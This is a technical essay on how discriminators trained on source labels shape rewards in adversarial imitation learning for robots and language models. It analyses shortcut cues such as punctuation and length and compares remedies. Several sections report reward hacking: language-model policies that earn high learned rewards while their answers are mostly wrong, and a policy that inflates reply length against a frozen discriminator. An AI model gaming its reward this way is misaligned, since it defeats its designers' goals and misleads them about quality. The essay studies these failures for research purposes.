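Researchers disagree about why neural networks favour simple solutions. One explanation is that gradient descent fits simple functions early. But *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* mentions experiments in which other optimisers also favoured simple solutions, perhaps because far more weight settings produce them. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found the bias in networks with random weights, before any training, and attributed it to the activation functions. If so, changing the training algorithm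 is unlikely to remove it.

It is less certain how much of this applies to discriminators for language. Many of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch, whereas a language discriminator is often a pretrained language model, which may find features related to meaning easy to use. *TextGAIL*, by Wu and colleagues, tested its discriminator's common sense by having it choose the sensible ending for a short story. Its training as a discriminator had used only real and generated text, but it chose correctly 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for choosing whichever ending a language model found more probable. The researchers credit pretraining, after comparing their discriminator with one that had none. Meaning can evidently affect a discriminator's score, but the test doesn't show how much it matters when punctuation favours the opposite judgement.

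### Judging meaning can require solving the task

A classifier can count semicolons in a proof without following it, but to find an invalid step it may need to do some of the mathematics. This is one reason to give the discriminator time to reason. Cai and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train both the policy and the critic to reason, and the critic works through the expert's answer and the policy's before deciding which is which. This helps the critic judge meaning, but it requires training a second reasoning model. The critic still earns its reward for naming the source correctly, which would be easier to do with a surface cue.

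However, checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two types of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the two types ranked valid routes above invalid ones 98.0 and 99.3 per cent of the time. The second type can also generate text, but it never produced a valid route. A discriminator may therefore be able to judge work that it could not produce.

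In the Hamiltonian test, the labels recorded correctness, and valid and invalid answers were reorderings of the same points, so there was no difference in wording or punctuation to exploit. When ordinary text is labeled by source, a classifier can use such differences, which is easier than judging correctness. In an early attempt, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) trained pretrained language models to judge whether a human or a model had written each token. The discriminators seemed able to spot poor machine text, but using them to choose answers did not produce promising improvements on language benchmarks.

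### What remains once the loss is small

Once a discriminator has learned an easy cue, the training signal for learning anything else weakens. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to an example's log-odds is D minus the label, so at the start, when D is about 0.5, every example has a gradient of about 0.5 in size. In the semicolon example at 1,000 tokens, once the discriminator has learned to count, the size falls to 0.04 for a typical expert reply and 0.02 for a typical policy reply. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.22 and accuracy is about 91 per cent, although the discriminator has learned nothing about meaning. Damani and colleagues' 80 per cent rule would then pause the discriminator until the policy changed.

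Misclassified examples still have a strong pull on the discriminator. An expert reply with 18 semicolons gets D = 0.08 and a pull of 0.92, which pushes the discriminator toward some other feature that marks the expert. That feature may be another surface cue. On the peer reviews, one of the classifiers that Dugan and colleagues trained used only stylistic features such as punctuation, function words and parts of speech, and its AUC rounded to 1.00. At that point, almost no examples are left from which the classifier can learn about meaning.

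In gradient starvation, a network learns one feature first, and the others then receive too little gradient to develop. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that an early preference for simple functions can't by itself explain why a network doesn't pick up better features later. It adds that cross-entropy favours solutions with a large margin, meaning that examples lie far from the decision boundary relative to the size of the weights. This can favour one feature over another even if both are equally simple. For instance, a semicolon count that differs by ten between the sources can produce a large margin with a small weight, whereas a yes-or-no signal for correctness needs a larger weight to produce the same margin. Rescaling the inputs would change that comparison, so the effect depends on how the discriminator represents each feature.

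Training for too long may worsen the bias toward simple features. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that this bias can become extreme in small networks as the loss approaches zero. It also suggests that networks trained to a very small loss may be harder to adapt to a new task. A discriminator has to adapt in this way each time it is refitted, so an almost perfect first fit could make later refits harder, although the proof covers only two-layer networks.

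More data can help when the shortcut is imperfect. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as minimizing a total description length, which is the length of the rule plus an amount for each example proportional to the remaining loss. Semicolons leave a loss of 0.22 per reply, so a rule about meaning can save at most 0.22 per reply. If that rule takes 1,000 more units to describe, it gives a shorter total only after about 4,500 replies. If several surface cues together bring the remaining loss down to 0.01, it needs 100,000 replies. Both reply counts are illustrations, but demonstration sets are often small, and Wiliński and colleagues used only 500 demonstrations in one of their conditions. Kasetty and colleagues tested their account on partly synthetic data, where networks switched between features in the predicted order.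 They also identify cases in which less data is safer because it keeps a network from learning complex, unreliable cues.

### Implicit reward models and token-level cues

How a model computes its score also affects how much it depends on particular words. Razin and colleagues compared two types of reward model, both trained on pairs of answers in which one is labelled as preferred. An explicit reward model computes its score with an added layer, as Chi and colleagues' discriminator does. An implicit reward model instead uses β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Both types used the same starting models, data and loss, so only the reward calculation differed.

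In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

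The paper's mathematics explains how a score can end up backwards. For an explicit model whose internal states stay fixed, a training step changes the reward of a new answer in proportion to

h_new · (h_preferred − h_rejected),

where each h is the internal state at the end of an answer. An answer gains if its state resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one, whatever words it uses. For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the two answers share tokens. Raising the probability of "yes" at some point in a reply takes probability away from "certainly", which could have stood in the same place. The reward for a paraphrase can therefore fall while the reward for the original rises.

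The researchers then trained both types on ordinary data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures are the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the models:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
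| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same benchmark | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | A second mathematics benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the kind of task stayed the same, most of all in mathematics. After training on chat, however, they were ten points better on mathematics and code. A general weakness would have shown up there too, so this pattern supports the explanation that they depend on particular tokens. The Hamiltonian test rules out another explanation, that implicit models do badly because they must learn to produce good answers in order to recognise them.

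The accuracies were measured on preference labels, so they are not direct evidence about discriminators. The equations apply more readily, because a discriminator trained on pairs can use the same loss, with the expert's answer as the preferred one and the policy's as the rejected one. Many discriminators have the explicit design and would avoid the particular fault that reverses the ranking of paraphrases, but a discriminator that took its score from a language model's token probabilities could have this fault.

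The explicit design doesn't make a discriminator score texts by meaning. In the controlled test, the labels separated agreement from disagreement, so the difference between the internal states reflected meaning. With source labels, the same formula becomes h_new · (h_expert − h_policy). If those states differ mainly because the expert text has fewer semicolons, any text with few semicolons scores higher, regardless of its meaning. Even with preference labels, the explicit models' performance fell from 0.752 to 0.665 on paraphrases and translations.

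### Direct evidence on punctuation

No published study appears to have isolated punctuation or token counts in a discriminator whose score then served as a policy's reward. That such a discriminator would reward semicolons or a favourite word is an inference from the mechanisms above, supported by related experiments. Dugan and colleagues found that trained classifiers use these cues, but did not train a policy against one. Pang and colleagues' policy exploited the ellipsis, but its reward did not come from source labels. Wiliński and colleagues trained a policy against a discriminator, but the discriminator's inputs were scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of various topics, and length, so it could not count punctuation. Direct measurements in discriminators are mostly of length and format.

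The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could train a discriminator on source labels, then add or remove semicolons in finished outputs without changing any words, and measure how much the score changes. They could then train one policy against that discriminator and another against a copy that receives text with standardized punctuation, and count the semicolons in both policies' outputs during training. If only the first policy's count moved toward and then past the expert's level, the discriminator's use of punctuation would be the likely cause.

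## Training on who produced an output instead of how good it is

Source labels give every policy output a 0, including the good ones. As the policy improves, the discriminator is therefore trained to give low scores to more and more good outputs.

Suppose the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and the expert and the policy each supply half the training data. When the policy is right 60 per cent of the time, a classifier that checks only correctness has an AUC of 0.65, counting ties as half. That AUC falls to 0.55 when the policy reaches 80 per cent, and to 0.5 at 90 per cent. The semicolon count from the earlier example keeps its AUC of 0.97 throughout, as long as the policy's use of semicolons doesn't change. When the policy is right 80 per cent of the time, 47 per cent of the correct answers in the training data are labelled 0 because they came from the policy. The discriminator can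 lower its loss on the correct answers only by using something other than correctness to distinguish the policy's from the expert's.

### Two irrelevant blocks on a table

Żołna, Reed and colleagues showed how this affects a robot's training in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019). In their central test, a simulated robot arm learned to lift a red block. A person had steered the arm through 100 demonstrations. The discriminator compared single frames from these demonstrations with single frames from the policy's attempts, and the policy's reward was −log(1−D). For evaluation only, the simulator gave one point for each step on which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

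The researchers then put a blue and a green block, both irrelevant to the task, on the table. The robot looked the same in the demonstrations and in the policy's attempts. Behavioural cloning, which has no discriminator, did about as well as before, so the extra blocks had not made the demonstrations much harder to copy. All the adversarial imitation baselines did worse, though one that trained a very small discriminator on top of a fixed, random image network still performed reasonably, apparently because irrelevant details are harder to pick out of random features.

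The demonstrations started from only 100 arrangements of the blocks, while the policy's episodes started from new ones. The discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising those 100 arrangements. The policy had no control over where the blocks started, so it could do little to look more like the expert.

To test this explanation, Żołna and colleagues started the policy's training episodes from arrangements that occurred in the demonstrations, so the positions of the extra blocks no longer revealed whether an episode came from the policy or the demonstrations. The baseline they trained this way did much better, even though they still evaluated it on new arrangements. This is good evidence that the connection between the blocks and the label caused the poor performance, because the blocks stayed on the table and only that connection changed.

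They also collected 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The baseline's discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 and the new ones below 0.5, so it misclassified new expert behaviour as the policy's. The same comparison is an easy check for any adversarial system. If held-out demonstrations score far below the training ones, the discriminator has memorised particular examples.

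In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame 0, as a discriminator would if an irrelevant cue perfectly separated the two. The policy could still learn something, because the researchers mixed the demonstrations into its training data. It scored roughly half as much as their best method on plain lifting, and fewer than 5 points out of 200 with the extra blocks.

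### Making the discriminator unlearn the cue

The remedy uses a second set of images that carry no information about the task. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm had done anything useful. If a discriminator can distinguish the expert's early frames from the policy's, it must be using features irrelevant to the task.

Write G for the discriminator's usual objective, which is the sum of log D over demonstration frames and log(1−D) over policy frames. The new objective is

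G(ordinary frames) − G(early frames).

The minus sign trains the discriminator to misclassify the early frames, which makes it rely less on whatever cue it was using to classify them. The second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. Without that condition, it could learn to misclassify all of them, which would require using the same cue in reverse.

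The researchers also shortened the policy's episodes by ending an episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row. This tends to happen when the policy starts to succeed, so stopping there makes successful frames rare among the policy's outputs, and fewer of them are labeled 0. Stopping based on the true task score worked even better, but a designer who has that score has little need for a discriminator.

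Both methods in the table below use this early stopping. The figures are approximate best scores, out of 200, in the first twelve hours of training. "Distorted images" means the researchers randomly changed the brightness, cropping and rotation of the discriminator's images and added noise.

| Task | Early-frame constraint | Distorted images | Undistorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | No | 165 | 115 |
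| Lifting | Yes | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | No | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | Yes | 180 | 10 |

With distorted images, the constraint raised the score on the harder task from 30 to 180, which was better than the human demonstrators. Without the distortion, the score with the constraint was only 10. The constraint therefore depends on some other protection against memorising, and the score of 180 came from using the constraint and the distortion together.

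The method also worked when the researchers changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, and it matched the expert on four tasks with no deliberately added distraction. Standard adversarial imitation failed on those four tasks too. Apparently, a laboratory simulation can contain enough accidental differences to mislead a discriminator.

General restrictions on the discriminator helped much less. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, improved the standard method slightly, but the method still failed with the extra blocks. Żołna and colleagues point out that a discriminator must be able to detect the red block's position to reward lifting it, so it can also detect the positions of the other blocks. They add that irrelevant features are often easier to use, in which case a strong restriction could make the problem worse, and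 this fits the experiments on simplicity bias.

The constraint works only if the designer can find data in which every difference between the expert and the agent is irrelevant to the task. In the two tasks where the researchers varied the number of early frames, 1 to 20 frames worked well, and performance declined gradually beyond that. A feature that changes during the episode might not show up in the early frames.

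Language has no exact counterpart to the early frames, because the opening words of a reply already carry information about the answer. One possible substitute is to pair the two answers with an unrelated question, as Srivastava and colleagues did with reward models. If the discriminator can still tell the expert's answer from the policy's, it is relying on something other than whether the answer addresses the question. The constraint would push the discriminator to ignore punctuation, but also clarity and coherence.

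### Treating the policy's outputs as unlabelled

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) treat the policy's outputs, which would otherwise be labelled 0, as unlabelled. They argue that the designer usually wants the robot to complete the task, so the discriminator should separate successes from failures. The demonstrations are successes, but the policy's outputs are an unsorted mixture, mostly failures at first and increasingly successes as training continues.

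Learning from positive and unlabelled examples is an established problem, and its main idea is a subtraction. Let η be the share of successes among the policy's outputs, and assume that those successes look like the demonstrations. Then

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on policy outputs − η × loss on demonstrations,

where all three losses are averages computed as if the correct label were 0. The right-hand side needs no marked failures. The full objective adds η times the ordinary loss on demonstrations with label 1.

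A flexible network can make the right-hand side negative by memorising the demonstrations. A real loss on failures cannot be negative, so the method ignores any decrease below zero, or below a slightly negative threshold.

For example, suppose half of the policy's outputs are successes. One discriminator separates outputs by source, giving 0.99 to every demonstration and 0.01 to every policy output. A second separates them by success, giving 0.99 to every demonstration and every successful policy output, and 0.01 to every failed one. The losses below are calculated from the formulas with the allowance set to zero.

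| Discriminator separates by | Loss with source labels | Loss with unlabelled policy outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Success | 2.32 | 0.01 |

Training on source labels heavily penalises a discriminator for recognising the policy's successes, and the new objective removes nearly all of that penalty. But the new objective scores the two discriminators almost equally. It stops rewarding the discriminator for finding irrelevant differences without rewarding it for judging success, so the discriminator could still learn to rely on an easy surface cue.

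Xu and Denil tested their method on robot manipulation from images and on a standard benchmark, and they report that it beat a robust version of adversarial imitation by a large margin. The method needs a value for η, which cannot be determined from the labels and rises as the policy improves.

The method also assumes that the policy's successes look like the demonstrations. A consistent difference in style between two language models breaks this assumption. If the expert never uses semicolons, a correct answer with one resembles no demonstration, so an ideal discriminator trained this way would still give it 0. The method suits cases where the policy already produces some outputs that could pass for the expert's.

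### A discriminator that learned something relevant

A discriminator trained on source labels can also give a poor reward even when it picks up a feature that matters. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) studied imitation in Klask, a table game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. A policy trained in simulation with Ho and Ermon's method drifted passively towards the centre of the board and played badly.

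The researchers then took moments from expert play, changed only the distance between the peg and the ball, and scored each version with the discriminator. The log-odds in favour of the expert fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball. This is sensible, and the designers of the expert policy had themselves rewarded closeness. But the log-odds changed by only 0.09 over the whole range, which moves D from 0.50 to 0.52.

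Sohm and colleagues use the probe to measure what the score is sensitive to, and make no claim about why the policy failed. This reward may have been too flat to learn from, but the expert and the policy also differed in the speeds they commanded. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, whereas the policy could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65 per cent of its steps. The discriminator sees the commands as well as the positions, so it may have separated the two by speed alone.

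Their caution is justified, but their figures cast some doubt on the speed explanation too. If the policy moved that fast throughout training, a rule based only on speed would classify almost every step correctly. The discriminator's accuracy was only 55 to 60 per cent, and its loss was about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 expected from guessing. It seems to have made little use of speed, perhaps because the researchers froze it whenever its accuracy on the policy's steps passed 75 per cent. Retraining with the same speed limit for the policy and the demonstrations would settle the matter, as would withholding the commands from the discriminator.

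### Relabelling by the final answer

The label can be changed more directly for language models, because many of their tasks end in an answer that a program can compare with the expert's. In *Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) use this comparison to train a discriminator on worked solutions, which they call traces. They assign the label 1 to the expert's traces and to any policy trace that reaches the expert's final answer. They assign 0 to policy traces that reach a different answer and, optionally, to corrupted copies of the expert's traces.

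For school mathematics, the corruptions flip arithmetic signs, shift numbers by small random amounts, or swap the final answer with an earlier intermediate result. For medical questions, the researchers gave ChatGPT a correct trace and had it write a plausible but incorrect one. A corrupted copy keeps most of the expert's style but is no longer correct. The meaning-only corruption in the two tests for surface dependence is the same kind of edit, but here the corrupted copies are used as training data.

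A small example shows how each change affects a stylistic cue. In this example, there are 100 expert traces, all correct, and 200 policy traces, half of them correct. One stylistic habit perfectly identifies the source of each trace, and the corruptions leave it intact. The table gives the AUC of a classifier that uses only this habit and of one that uses only correctness. The AUC now measures how well each classifier separates examples labeled 1 from those labeled 0.

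| Labels | Habit only | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Answer agreement | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Answer agreement and 100 corrupted expert traces | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When traces are labeled by source, the expert's stylistic habit predicts the label better than correctness does. Labeling by answer agreement makes correctness the better predictor, but the habit is still useful because every trace in the expert's style is still labeled 1. The corrupted copies remove that advantage because they keep the expert's style but are labeled 0.

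The cancellation is exact only because the numbers balance. Early in training, when perhaps 40 of the 200 policy traces are correct, the habit still has an AUC of 0.66 with the corruptions included. Corruptions can also introduce new cues. If a number is randomly shifted, a discriminator may learn to spot that the arithmetic no longer adds up without learning to recognise a badly chosen method.

Fanconi and colleagues tested the labels on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Adding answer agreement raised the policy's accuracy from 31 to 56 per cent and the correlation between the learned reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. With the full set of corruptions, that correlation rose to 0.54. The reward's correlation with format was 0.11 with the corruptions, compared with 0.28 in one of the conditions without them.

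This ablation is the clearest evidence from language models that the label contributes to the fault, because the labels changed while the demonstrations and the task stayed the same. But it comes from one small model on one benchmark, and even at the best correlation, correctness explains less than half of the variation in the reward. The same model reached 79 per cent in the study's main experiments, so the ablation does not show the best the method can do.

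### When the reward rises and accuracy does not

Better labels did not stop policies from exploiting the reward. Fanconi and colleagues compared rewards of different density. The sparsest gives one score for the whole trace, and the densest gives a score for every token. In several runs the policy earned high rewards while its answers were mostly wrong:

| Model | Task | Reward | Accuracy | Best accuracy with another density |
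|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | School mathematics | Every token | 4% | 79% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Medical questions | Every token | 18% | 64% |
| Llama3.1-8B | School mathematics | Whole trace | 0% | 71% |

Guessing would score about 20 per cent on the medical questions. All three runs used answer agreement, and the researchers also set upper and lower limits on the reward to prevent this kind of exploitation. They kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, so an unlucky final training step probably doesn't explain these figures.

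Two of the three failures came from the densest reward. One likely reason is that the label describes the whole trace, so sound steps are labelled 0 if the solution goes wrong in its last line, and clumsy steps are labelled 1 if the solution happens to end well. Relabelling by the final answer corrects the label for the trace but leaves it unreliable for individual tokens. This doesn't explain why Llama3.1-8B failed with one score per trace, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training in general.

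A reward can fail as a training target and still be useful for choosing among finished answers. For Llama3.1-8B on school mathematics, choosing the answer with the highest every-token reward out of 16 raised accuracy from 57 to 67 per cent. Training, unlike selection, changes what the policy writes and can move it towards outputs that the discriminator has never learned to judge. In the run where Qwen2.5-3B had collapsed, choosing the highest-reward answer instead of a random one lowered accuracy from 3 per cent to 0.

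### Whether answer agreement is a verifier in disguise

An obvious objection is that answer agreement introduces information about correctness, although Fanconi and colleagues present their method as learning from demonstrations alone, in contrast to training with a verifier. On GSM8K, the expert's final answer is the answer key, so comparing the policy's answer with it is the same check a verifier would make. The researchers also use correctness to choose which checkpoint to keep.

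If the answer check supplies most of the benefit, using it directly as the reward should work at least as well. The study's comparison supports this. The table averages accuracy over three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B), with one learned score per trace. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
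| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.1% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.7% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| Medical questions | 70.8% | 71.2% | 74.6% |

Training with the verifier beat training with the learned reward for every model on every task, regardless of how dense the learned reward was. The learned reward clearly beat fine-tuning on school mathematics, but on the other two tasks it performed almost the same as fine-tuning on average. A designer who can check answers during training would do better to reward correct answers directly, unless the discriminator has some further use.

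A trained discriminator can score answers to new questions, while a verifier needs the correct answer to every question it scores. With 16 answers to each GSM8K problem from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the one with the highest learned reward raised accuracy from 70.1 to 81.4 per cent. Taking the most common answer, which requires no discriminator, raised it to 85.7 per cent, and weighting the votes by the reward added another 0.8 points. So the reward carries some information about correctness that voting misses, but not much.

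The objection also limits what the ablation proves. Answer agreement stops the discriminator from training against good policy outputs, but it also gives the discriminator information about which outputs are good. Either change could have raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.47. Applying Xu and Denil's method to the same problems would help separate the two effects, because that method also stops treating every policy output as bad but does not check answers.

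As a complaint about principle, however, the objection may be impossible to satisfy. Source labels alone cannot distinguish a correct answer from a habit that happens to mark the expert, so any remedy has to add information from elsewhere. Żołna and colleagues make this argument for robots, drawing on research into causality to argue that when several explanations fit the data equally well, choosing between them requires a further assumption. Their use of early frames assumes that nothing useful happens at the start of an episode. Answer agreement relies on a stronger assumption, that the final answer indicates whether the reasoning was good. The value of a remedy depends on how easily the designer can get the extra information and how often it is right.

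### Keeping the source label alongside an answer check

Training on source labels need not do harm when other rewards tie the discriminator and the policy to correctness. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a discriminator to judge whether short slices of mathematical reasoning were sound. The discriminator earned one reward for distinguishing reference slices from the policy's, and another when its judgements agreed with whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward added the verifier's result to the discriminator's average score for the policy's slices.

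They tested each part on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, starting from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 54.0 per cent:

| Reward for the policy | Training of the discriminator during the run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | None | 56.3% |
| Verifier and discriminator | Fixed | 58.6% |
| Verifier and discriminator | Agreement with the final answer | 59.4% |
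| Verifier and discriminator | Source labels | 60.2% |
| Verifier and discriminator | Both | 61.3% |

Training on source labels scored 0.8 points higher than training on agreement with the answer, which suggests that source labels are not always the worse choice. The gap is too small to rank the two, and neither hurt performance. Liu and colleagues note that the answer-based term is noisy, because a sound slice may belong to a solution that reaches the wrong answer. They credit the source labels with keeping the discriminator close to the reference reasoning.

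Two features of the setup probably protected it. The verifier contributed to the policy's reward throughout, so a policy that learned only to sound like the references would have lost that part of its reward. The discriminator had also been trained to judge soundness before the adversarial phase, on slices that a separate OpenAI model had marked. It therefore started with some ability to recognise sound reasoning, whereas the robots' discriminators had to learn a useful feature from source labels alone.

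In another experiment, Liu and colleagues wanted the policy to copy a style. They trained the discriminator to distinguish the reasoning of Google's Gemini from a DeepSeek model's, then used it to train the policy. Human experts could distinguish the policy's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3 per cent of the time before training and 55.9 per cent afterwards. Here the source label identified the style the designers wanted to teach, so the discriminator was supposed to reward style.

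### Positives from a fine-tuned model

Stories and open-ended advice have no final answer to compare, but an editor or a language model can still create corrupted demonstrations by breaking the logic of a text while keeping its style. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), which treats alignment from demonstrations as matching the distribution of the expert's outputs, instead changes the positive examples, using a fine-tuned model's outputs in place of the expert's.

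If the positives come from a fine-tuned model and the negatives come from the same model before fine-tuning, any trait that fine-tuning leaves unchanged appears equally in both, so the discriminator cannot use it to tell them apart. This removes many of the differences that would exist between a human writer and a language model, or between two models from different companies.

Using the fine-tuned model's outputs as positives does not remove the cues from habits that fine-tuning changes. Suppose the model writes two semicolons per 100 tokens before fine-tuning and 1.2 afterwards, while the expert writes one. Each semicolon then lowers the log-odds that a text is a positive by 0.52, compared with 0.70 when the expert's own texts are the positives. The cue is weaker but points the same way, so training against a frozen copy of this discriminator could still push the model to use fewer semicolons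 than the expert. *Inverse-RLignment* notes that an explicit reward model can be extrapolated to produce better outputs than the demonstrations, and the same extrapolation applies to punctuation.

The fine-tuned model's mistakes also become positive examples. Damani and colleagues' fine-tuned model produced repetitive stories, and a discriminator trained with those stories as positives could learn to reward the repetition.

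## What happens when the discriminator is fixed

Once the discriminator is fitted and frozen, the designer no longer needs the demonstrations and can use the same reward to train other policies. *FMP* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, points out that a discriminator trained alongside the policy needs retraining for every new policy, using all the demonstrations each time. But a frozen discriminator's score still compares the expert with the policy as it was at the time of the fit, even after training has changed the policy.

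### Why an old score misleads

Suppose the discriminator trained on outputs from an early policy, π₀. By the proof that Ma and colleagues give, its ideal score is log(ρ/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, whatever the policy does later. Averaged over the outputs of a later policy π, log(ρ/π₀) equals

KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ ρ).

The second term draws the policy towards the expert, as it does with an up-to-date discriminator. The first term rewards the policy for moving away from its starting point, π₀. With an up-to-date discriminator, the current policy takes the place of π₀, so the first term is zero. With a fixed discriminator, the policy can go past the expert and keep gaining reward as long as its divergence from π₀ grows faster than its divergence from the expert.

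In the earlier example, the expert writes type A replies 80 per cent of the time and the policy writes them 20 per cent of the time. A discriminator fitted at that point scores A 2.77 higher than B. Refitting it as the policy changes would close the gap by the time the policy reached 80 per cent. If the designer freezes the discriminator instead, the gap stays at 2.77, and the policy with the highest reward writes only type A replies.

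A KL penalty measured from π₀ can prevent this. With the penalty, the total becomes

(1 − β) KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ ρ),

and at β = 1 the best policy is the expert itself, even though the discriminator never changes. In the example, the best policy writes type A 80 per cent of the time at β = 1, 98 per cent at β = 0.5 and practically always at β = 0.1. Some researchers do combine a fixed discriminator with a KL penalty. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) trains a discriminator once for each image generator and then runs reinforcement learning with such a penalty.

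β is usually far smaller for language models. Wiliński and colleagues set it to 0.01, and Chi and colleagues set it to 0.001. These values cancel at most 1 per cent of the reward for moving away.

### A frozen discriminator that favoured length

The clearest measurement comes from Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED (projected alignment reward estimated from demonstrations). Its discriminator takes only eight numbers as input for each reply. Two are another language model's ratings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Five are the proportions of topics that a statistical model found in the texts, and the last is length in tokens divided by 2,048. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in total, so anyone can see what it rewards. The policy's reward is log D.

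GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy, Qwen2.5-3B, served both. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on the demonstrations, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 1,250 steps. They fitted the initial discriminators on the demonstrations and on replies sampled from the reference model, which was the fine-tuned policy before reinforcement learning. In one run they froze these discriminators, and in the other they kept refitting them.

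| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length over the first 50 steps (tokens) | 574 | 553 |
| Mean length over the last 50 steps (tokens) | 1,480 | 648 |
| Distance from the expert's lengths, adults / children (tokens) | 948 / 987 | 174 / 133 |
| AUC on held-out prompts, adults / children | 0.094 / 0.057 | 0.546 / 0.533 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. The distance in the third row is how far the policy's lengths would have to shift, on average, to match the expert's distribution. The AUC averaged 0.076 with the frozen discriminators, so a demonstration outscored a policy reply in only about one pair in 13. With the refitted discriminators, the AUC averaged 0.54.

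The win rates compare each policy with Qwen2.5-3B before fine-tuning and exclude ties. Fine-tuning alone gave a win rate of 79.0 per cent. Training against the frozen reward therefore undid most of that gain, while training against the refitted reward added to it. In a direct comparison, the policy from the refitted run won 84.2 per cent of the time.

### Where the preference for length came from

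In the frozen discriminator for adults, the coefficient was +2.57 on length and +2.75 on squared length. In the one for children, they were +3.75 and +0.88. Length also appears in products with the other features, so these coefficients don't give its whole effect. The table shows how the log-odds change if a reply grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens while its ratings stay at 7 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness. The calculation uses the published coefficients and illustrative ratings, and it leaves out the topics.

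| Term | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.13 | +1.66 |
| Length squared | +1.22 | +0.39 |
| Length × helpfulness | −0.55 | −1.40 |
| Length × harmlessness | +1.07 | +1.72 |
| Total | +2.87 | +2.37 |

The extra 906 tokens multiply the odds in favour of the expert by about 18 for adults and 11 for children, even though neither rating changes. In the discriminator for children, length has the most effect when a reply is harmless but unhelpful, such as a long refusal.

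The KL penalty was too weak to offset this. If an adult reply starts at D = 0.5, the added length raises log D by 0.64. At β = 0.01, that gain outweighs the penalty for a KL divergence of up to 64. Quadrupling an output's probability counts as 1.39 on the same scale.

Early in training, the fine-tuned policy's replies averaged 574 tokens in one run and 553 in the other, already more than the 532-token average of GPT-5.1's demonstrations. These averages don't support the obvious explanation that the discriminator learned to associate long replies with the expert because the policy's replies were shorter. The initial discriminators could also barely separate the two sources, with an AUC of 0.522 at the start of the refitted run.

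A difference in the spread of reply lengths could produce the same preference. Suppose the expert's and the policy's reply lengths both follow bell curves with a mean of 550 tokens, but the standard deviation is 110 for the expert and 100 for the policy. An ideal discriminator that uses only length then has an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Yet it gives a 1,450-token reply log-odds of +6.9, or D = 0.999, because the policy is even less likely than the expert to write one that long. Neither source ever writes a reply of that length, so the score is an extrapolation.

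This would fit both the positive coefficients on squared length and the way the researchers collected the texts, since they capped the policy's replies at 2,048 tokens but did not clip longer demonstrations. But they don't report the spreads, so the explanation remains a guess. Whatever the cause, the discriminator was not safe to freeze, even though its AUC was near 0.5 before training.

### Two controls

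When Wiliński and colleagues repeated both runs without the length feature, the win rates were 83.7 per cent with frozen discriminators and 84.6 per cent with refitted ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Freezing did serious damage only when the discriminator could use length, which is good evidence that length was the cause.

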